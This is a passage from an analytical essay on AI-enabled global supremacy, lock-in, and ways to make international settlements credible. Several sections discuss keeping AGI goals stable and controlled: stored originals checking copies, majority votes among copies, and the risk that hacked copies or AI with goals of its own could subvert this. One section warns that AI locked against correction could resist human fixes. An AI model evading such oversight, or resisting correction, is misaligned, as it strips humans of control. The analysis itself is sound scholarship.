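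Storing the original AI wouldn't stop a working copy from changing its goals as it learned about the world, so the institution could restart the original for important decisions. It could give several copies the evidence in different orders and take a majority vote, or have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, a cautious institution could forbid them to think about it, or even halt technological progress so that no new questions came up.

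The institution would also have to stop anyone from overthrowing it, which might require a great deal of surveillance. In 2022, renting a computer about as powerful as a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour. At that price, using one to watch each person on Earth day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times world output. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade. They also think an institution could manage with much less surveillance, so long as it stopped others from building weapons of mass destruction, gathering a rival force or escaping into space.

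In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. Every police and military robot would obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building robots that didn't. The power would store copies of the AGI in many places and restart the original from time to time to check the others. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

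The leader would not need all this technology at once. If a government could secure its power for 10 years, it might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the chance of failure falls from one stage to the next. If the chance stayed at 10%, the government would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and would fail eventually. If the chance started at 10% and halved at each stage, the government would have about an 81% chance of never failing.

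### What would have to go right

An AI-run institution is only as reliable as its AI's loyalty to the institution's goals. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to guarantee this loyalty, but they think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. It could limit itself to AI about as capable as people, test it for as long as it liked and ban anything more dangerous. However, a state could be this patient only after it had won. To win, it would probably have rushed to build and use the most capable AI it could, and those systems might already be running its army. If they had goals of their own, it would be too late for careful testing.

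Secure copies are harder to guarantee than the 1 in 100,000 figure suggests, because it holds only if the copies fail independently. Five copies of the same program share the same flaws, and a hacker who can alter one may be able to alter all of them. The most valuable target would be the original version that the institution uses to check the rest. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need. They suspect that some attacks might do worldwide damage only if power were very centralised.

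The institution must also face no outsider of equal or greater strength. Finnveden and colleagues mention Japan, which almost completely gave up guns while it was isolated and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A rival can also weaken an institution without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. If a single institution ruled the Earth, the only outsiders left would be aliens, whom we probably won't meet for billions of years. But it would first have to overcome, or get the agreement of, every nuclear-armed state.

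These requirements also conflict with one another. The safest way to keep an AI's goals stable is to stop improving it, but a state that did this while it still had rivals would give them time to catch up. Million-year stability therefore seems plausible only for a power that has already won completely. A state that was merely far ahead would have to keep taking risks with new AI to stay ahead.

### Coups, heirs and changes of mind

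Governments have often fallen because their own soldiers would not fight for them, but soldiers can also save a government by refusing to fight for plotters. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. Machines that always obeyed would make a mutiny almost impossible, but they would also obey anyone who took control of them. Davidson warns that a small group could use obedient AI to automate a government and much of the economy. The group would then need far fewer willing supporters than past plotters did.

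Such a coup could leave the country's supremacy intact, because the new rulers would inherit the same lead and machines. They might also abandon every treaty their predecessors had signed. For a weaker state that had accepted the old terms, this could be worse than the leading country's decline, because the state would be subject to new rulers and still have no means of resisting them.

A dominant coalition could also split. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can leave the other 49 behind, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might never form the first coalition. He thinks a shared ideology could hold the coalition together, and that a single country would be even less likely to split, because its government could stop a breakaway group. Democratic allies do share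 an ideology, but they have fallen out over tariffs, with far less at stake.

Rulers also die, and their successors often want something different. According to Caplan, succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. MacAskill suggests that AGI might remove this source of change, either by curing ageing or by letting a ruler leave behind an exact copy of his mind. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s filling the Politburo, the police and the army entirely with copies of himself. But the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose analysis Finnveden and colleagues cite, found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, evidently because most lose power in other ways first.

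In a democracy, a change of government is supposed to change policy, so an AI that protected the constitution would have to protect each new government's right to abandon its predecessor's promises. It might also have to decide who the new government was. If two candidates claimed to have won and both gave orders to the army, the AI would have to obey one of them or neither. Its founders could give it rules for this in advance, but people have often disagreed about what the rules meant in such cases.

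The leader could also change its mind. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might give up power or come to hold different values, although he thinks serious reflection would be less likely with no one to argue back. A ruler might use technology to fix his own beliefs permanently. That would make him more predictable, but a weaker state would be no better off if he believed he had a right to break treaties.

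So lasting supremacy would preserve the leader's power to set terms, but not any particular terms. An AI built to enforce whatever the leader wanted would move the border in the river treaty on request. The neighbour would need an AI that kept the border in place even against the leader's orders. To provide one, the leader would have to give up its own power to change the terms later, and Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that almost nobody would choose to.

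## Could the terms be made to outlast the leader's supremacy?

While an AI leader is ahead, weaker states have to worry that it will rewrite the terms of a settlement, and the leader has to worry that they will do the same once its lead is gone. A lasting settlement therefore needs something to restrain the leader while it is ahead and something to hold the other states to the terms afterwards. Most proposals handle one of these problems much better than the other.

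### Offers made from strength

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. He proposes that the United States build it with its closest democratic allies and share the civilian benefits with a wider group of countries. Once this alliance was clearly going to win the race, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and give them a share of the benefits, and in return they would stop trying to build superintelligence and accept rules on safety. He expects them to agree because they would know they had lost.

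Waiting that long gets the leader the best terms, but by then nobody could punish it for breaking its promise of non-interference. Governments have seen similar promises fail. In 2003 Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and gained normal relations with the West. Eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea's government said the deal had been a trick to disarm him. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Libya was years away from a bomb and Ukraine did not control the launch codes, so neither gave up a working deterrent, whereas China would be giving up the means to protect the one it has.

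It is easier to see why the other countries might keep to such a deal. Aschenbrenner's model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five nuclear powers kept their weapons, offered help with civilian nuclear energy and promised to negotiate disarmament. The five have not disarmed, yet most of the other members have kept their side of the bargain since 1970, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. The countries without nuclear weapons could rely on inspectors to check on their neighbours, many had a nuclear-armed ally, and few wanted to pay for an arms race. But they dealt with several nuclear powers that restrained one another, whereas under Aschenbrenner's plan there would be only one superintelligent power.

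Dario Amodei proposed something similar in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, keep chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the bargain than competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991". The real 1991 is a mixed precedent, since Russia and the United States each later left an arms treaty that no longer suited them.

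In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei added limits on the democracies. He argued that they should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents, and never for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. Such limits might protect other countries indirectly, by making it harder for a would-be dictator to inherit the coalition's lead, but they would not stop an elected government from moving a rival's border. Amodei later called for the industry to slow down, which would make it hard for the coalition to stay ahead unless its lead is large or its rivals slow down too.

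### Why a future superpower would struggle to reassure anyone

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling." Their fairly modest aim is to keep a frightened rival from starting a preventive war, and they see two main obstacles. The first is the power-shift problem, in which a promise or penalty that would restrain the United States today may not restrain it when it is far stronger. The second is the type-shift problem, in which the people in charge may change, or the same people may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

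Their model shows why some reassurances work better than others. Suppose that a preventive war would cost each side 10 and that being trampled would cost the rival 100. An aggressive leader would gain 50 by trampling it, and a restrained leader would gain nothing. The rival cannot tell which kind of leader it faces, and it would rather fight now than be trampled later. The leader can try to reassure it with a cost of 60, which can take four forms:

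| Form of reassurance | Example | Aggressive leader's result if it tramples | Its result if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | a public promise that it would be disgraced for breaking | −10 | 0 |
| Sunk cost | a large one-off gift to poor countries | −10 | −60 |
| Instalment costs | the same gift spread over many years | −10 | −60 |
| Recoverable deposit | assets that it loses only if it breaks its word | −10 | 0 |

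A sunk cost is gone whatever the leader does next, so an aggressive leader still gains 50 by trampling. Paying it doesn't prove good intentions either. An aggressive leader would pay up to 60, because settling saves it a war that costs 10 and lets it collect 50 afterwards. A restrained leader would pay only up to 10, so any price that deters the aggressive leader also deters the restrained one. Instalments fail too, because the leader owes them whether or not it keeps its word.

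Tied hands and deposits do change what an aggressive leader wants to do. But with tied hands, the penalty for breaking a promise depends on other people's anger. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seems to gain from it. Foreign governments usually punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it again, but a state that dominates the world may not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some cost would remain, because most leaders would rather be admired than rule as tyrants, but they doubt it would be enough.

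A deposit does not depend on anyone's anger to take effect. In one version of the model, it can also reveal the leader's intentions, because an aggressive leader who dreads leaving its advantage unused would rather fight immediately than pay it. But the deposit must be at least as large as what the leader would gain by breaking the terms. If AI raised the value of dominance from 50 to 500, a deposit of 60 would be too small.

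The type-shift problem has its own threshold. If goodwill alone restrains the leader, the rival will wait only while the chance of a change for the worse is no greater than its loss from a war divided by its loss from being trampled. Here those losses are 10 and 100, so the threshold is 10%. If each election had a 5% chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, the total risk would pass 10% at the third election.

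Patell and Guest apply this to tied hands too, but the problem seems less serious there than they suggest. In their own model, a penalty big enough to stop an aggressive leader would also stop a restrained leader who had turned aggressive. The penalty could still be too small if a later leader values dominance more than anyone expected when the two sides set it.

### Taking the option away

The leader could instead try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, it could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specifications of American AI systems, the documents that describe how developers want a model to behave. Even a rule that the government could easily delete would be some evidence of its intentions. A rule that every American system always obeyed would be a real guarantee, because the AI would refuse to help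 attack another country's sovereignty.

Nobody yet knows how to build an AI that refuses so reliably. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can also cheaply train it to stop refusing. Chip features might prevent a model from acquiring certain abilities, but the designers of one such scheme think the technology may take several years to develop. And an AI that never designed a weapon might still help invent a material or sensor that people could later turn into a weapon.

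AI systems also help build their successors. To preserve the guarantee, each system would have to refuse to work on any new model that lacked the same rule. Patell and Guest warn that this could be dangerous, because people need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. A government could also use the same technique to lock in bad principles.

The United States could adopt weaker restraints sooner by changing its own laws. Congress could insist on a say before any first strike, but it would need to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that were likely to last more than a week, so similar wording might miss an AI-driven attack that involved no soldiers and ended within hours. In exceptional circumstances, the president can also limit notice of a covert operation to eight members of Congress. Patell and Guest suggest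 closing such gaps and ending the exemption that lets the Pentagon leave some secret weapons programmes out of its reports to Congress. They admit that tightening these rules might convince rivals that an AI superweapon was on its way.

As a deposit, the United States could permanently house many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely for ordinary work. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids a problem with depositing money, which is that a patient aggressor could wait until the agreed date, get the money back and then attack. Patell and Guest also consider deposits that grow with the economy, or ones that AI could not make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts.

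The leader might try to take the chips back by force at the same moment it attacked. It would then have to surprise two countries instead of one, which is harder, though perhaps not for a state with a decisive advantage. The host would have to notice the attack within minutes and be willing to make an enemy of the world's strongest state.

Weapons could also have built-in limits. An "active shield", an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler, can fire only after somebody has attacked. Such weapons would have to make up most of the leader's arsenal, and rivals would need a way to check that it was not secretly building ordinary ones. Both sides would also have reasons to fool the shield. The leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and a rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A missile that switches itself off when it crosses a certain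 border is simpler, since it only has to track its own position.

These shields would still belong to the leader. Rivals would be safer with their own defences, which they could keep using whatever the leader later decided. At Reykjavik in 1986, President Reagan offered to share his planned missile defences with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev did not believe him, and pointed out that the United States would not even share dairy equipment. A rival that received a shield designed by a far more advanced AI would also have to wonder whether it had a hidden off switch.

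If the leader launched a first strike, the last of these mechanisms would automatically damage the leader's own assets, for instance by cutting power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest compare it to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any party to the deal could report a serious violation, and United Nations sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. But snapback applied only to Iran. When the United States left the deal in 2018, it faced no automatic penalty, and Iran could respond only by breaking its own commitments. A settlement with an AI leader would need a penalty that fell on the strongest party, and nobody has yet made such a penalty work.

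### How uncertainty helps

So far the rival has been certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest consider that certainty unrealistic, and find that restraint becomes much more feasible without it. In the example, a rival that is certain of the coming advantage will attack if it sees more than a 10% chance that the United States would abuse it. Suppose instead that the rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States would get it. It would then attack only if it put the chance of abuse above 40%. Modest reassurances might well bring its estimate below 40%, even if they could never bring it down to 10%.

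The rival may also expect to catch up one day, in which case the reassurance has to last only until then. If nuclear weapons raised the rival's losses in a preventive war from 10 to 80, it would wait, even if it was certain the leader would gain the advantage, unless it thought the leader was at least 80% likely to abuse it.

Much of this uncertainty will disappear if the lead becomes real. A government that has just watched its opponent disable a satellite network in an hour will no longer doubt that AI can provide a great advantage. The reassurances that are easier to give are therefore most useful early on, and may allow time to arrange stronger ones. But they would protect only a rival's survival, so a leader could keep every promise that Patell and Guest discuss and still demand better terms on trade, arms or a disputed island.

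### A temporary government with an expiry date

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) would limit the leader by dividing control of its AI and making the arrangement temporary. Whoever builds AGI first will probably decide whose instructions it follows. If AI then improved itself fast enough, the project's board could end up governing the world. MacAskill and Hadshar think this possibility is a reason to want several countries on the board.

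The members would be democracies, most likely the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Each would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes were allocated by population, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Giving every country one vote would mean that each person in about 100 small countries had at least 100 times the voting power of an American, which the United States would be unlikely to accept. Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, but MacAskill and Hadshar are reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power.

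They use a simple calculation to show why more members would make the project safer. If each country's leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into a dictatorship, and four leaders would have to agree, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that leaders turn authoritarian independently, but the same crisis or political movement could affect several democracies at once. It also assumes that a leader needs the others' votes, but if all the data centres were in one country, its president might need only the army's support.

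Fixed votes would also become outdated. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that shares based on today's populations could become very disproportionate. In the Security Council, Britain and France still have the vetoes they received in 1945. Partly for this reason, MacAskill and Hadshar want the whole arrangement to end after a set number of years, when the members would renegotiate it with the help of much better AI.

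Their precedent is Intelsat, which the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members' votes were based on their investment, so the American company Comsat started with 61% of them. The founders called the terms interim and agreed to hold a conference in 1969 on permanent ones. The negotiations lasted until 1971, and the new agreement came into force in 1973. It capped any member's share of the board's votes at 40% and in time ended Comsat's management of the system.

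The United States did give up its majority, but the date did not force it to. The interim terms were to stay in force until permanent ones replaced them, so it would have kept its majority if the talks had failed. It compromised largely because a satellite link needs a ground station at each end. Comsat could not sell a telephone call to Paris without the French, and other countries could build their own systems, as the Soviet Union and its allies did. An AI leader might not need other countries' cooperation to use its technology.

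States have sometimes honoured an expiry date when nobody could force them to. In 1977 the United States agreed to hand over the Panama Canal at the end of 1999, and it did so at the height of its power, ten years after invading Panama without much difficulty. By then the canal mattered less to the American navy, and keeping it would have angered most of Latin America. But in January 2025 President Trump said that the United States was taking it back.

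China's promise over Hong Kong held up less well. In 1984 China agreed with Britain that the city would keep its own system for 50 years after the 1997 handover. In 2020 it imposed a national security law that Britain considered a breach of the agreement. Britain protested and offered many of Hong Kong's people a route to citizenship, but could do little else.

A powerful state seems to honour an expiry date if holding on would be more trouble than it is worth. Control of a superintelligence could be worth more than any canal, so a treaty date alone would probably not end it. It would help if the members had divided the machines from the start, so that the system could not run without several governments' approval, and if that approval lapsed on the agreed date. But they would have to insist on this while the leading country still needed them. MacAskill and Hadshar note that other countries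 might win access to the AI by threatening war or withholding parts for chipmaking. Both threats lose their force if the leader pulls far enough ahead.

### Settling while each side can still refuse

States could also negotiate before anyone has a decisive lead, when each still needs the other's consent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest, despite the objection that whoever stops first loses the race.

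In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races while its rival pauses is more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a disaster for both states. Payoffs are scaled so that winning and keeping control is worth 1. If the winner keeps control, the other state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, each state loses C.

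If the rivals are evenly matched, each prefers to pause when the other pauses as long as

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))/(2(1 − s)) − 1.

Each prefers to pause even when the other races as long as

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)/(2(1 − s)) − 1.

Here s is the chance that a winner that raced keeps control, or 0.85. B is the boost from racing, which equals (1 − s)/σ, and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. When σ is small, the stronger side can be fairly sure of winning. Putting numbers into these formulas, and into the matching ones for unequal rivals, gives the lowest cost of disaster at which each state would pause:

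| Situation | Pauses if the other side pauses | Pauses even if the other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Even rivals, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Even rivals, but the loser keeps 30% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Even rivals, winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| A leader with an 88% chance of winning an equal race | any cost | 1.4 |
| That leader's rival | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Suppose both governments think losing control would be 2.5 times as bad as winning safely would be good. Evenly matched rivals could then keep a moratorium, because each prefers to pause if the other does. They could also end up racing, because each prefers to race if it expects the other to, so the result depends on trust. If one side were clearly ahead, the two would not reach an agreement even with the same fear of losing control, because the leader would pause but its rival would race to overtake it.

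However, a lead doesn't always make agreement harder. If both sides thought the disaster would be five times as bad, the leader would pause whatever its rival did, and the rival would then prefer to pause too. With the same beliefs, evenly matched rivals would still need to trust each other.

A worse disaster deters states here, unlike in Tan's model of the race, because a state that pauses and still wins has a safe AI. The second row of the table shows that if the loser could count on keeping 30% of the prize, much less fear would be enough to sustain a pause. A leader would therefore find it easier to get a moratorium if it could credibly promise not to crush the loser, which is the kind of reassurance that Patell and Guest discuss.

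The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of very bad outcomes. If racing carried a 5% risk, the threshold for evenly matched rivals to pause together would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. The model also represents the race as a single decision that both sides make with the same view of the danger. The race ends when one side succeeds, so the loser never builds a second and perhaps less safe superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates in practice but argue that governments have taken the danger more seriously since 2023.

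While a moratorium lasted, fear of losing control of its own AI would restrain the stronger state, and the weaker one too if it shared that fear. Neither would have to trust the other's goodwill, and the two could negotiate terms on territory or arms while both still had working deterrents. But if researchers solved the control problem, the reason to pause would be gone, and the stronger state could resume development while still ahead.

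### Could anyone detect cheating?

Aschenbrenner thinks an early agreement between close rivals would be extremely unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy, so he wants to get ahead first. A few hidden nuclear warheads hardly matter when two countries have thousands each, but a few months of secret AI work might matter a great deal if progress became very fast.

An early agreement therefore depends on inspection. Patell and Guest write that inspectors would have to check both that the AI systems they know about have the limits their owner describes and that no other powerful systems exist. The second claim is probably harder to confirm, because it could require tracking a large share of a country's computing power.

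Arms control offers an encouraging example and a discouraging one. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The 1972 convention that banned biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on them afterward.

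AI shares features with both. The most advanced chips come from a few enormous factories, where inspectors could count them, although they might struggle to find chips that a country had already stockpiled. A better algorithm is more like a germ, because a small team can develop it in an ordinary building. In a 2025 study, Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that governments could eventually monitor projects that use thousands of advanced chips in six largely independent ways, including security features inside the chips, separate devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or is untested against a determined cheat.

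Inspections can also reveal too much. The country with the better AI would fear that foreign inspectors might learn how to copy it, and the other country might fear that inspectors were choosing targets for sabotage. The inspectors might need devices that report only whether a data centre has broken the rules, and both sides would have to trust those devices.

A threat of sabotage could back up the inspections, but only while the side it was aimed at had not pulled too far ahead. The two sides would do best to agree on inspections before either had much to hide.

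### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by late November 2026

The United States and China agreed to open new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They held the first round in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

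The US and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

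By mid-November the incident channel was still under development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave no starting date and did not explain how either side would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. He also said the governments planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Experts who know how the other side tests its models would be better prepared to write inspection rules later, though the exchange itself would fall far short of inspection.

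Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders still agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

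Bessent gave the most specific account the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the new rule would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

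An inspector could hardly verify a rule that humans must make the decisions, because an officer who approves whatever a machine recommends looks much like one who decides independently. Both governments may keep to the rule anyway, since no leader wants a software fault to start a war. The incident channel could last for the same reason. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and it remained in place after the Soviet Union collapsed because the American and Russian governments still want it.

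Terms that would require one side to give up an advantage are further from agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States was discussing guardrails with China while trying to widen a lead that might one day make China's consent unnecessary. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
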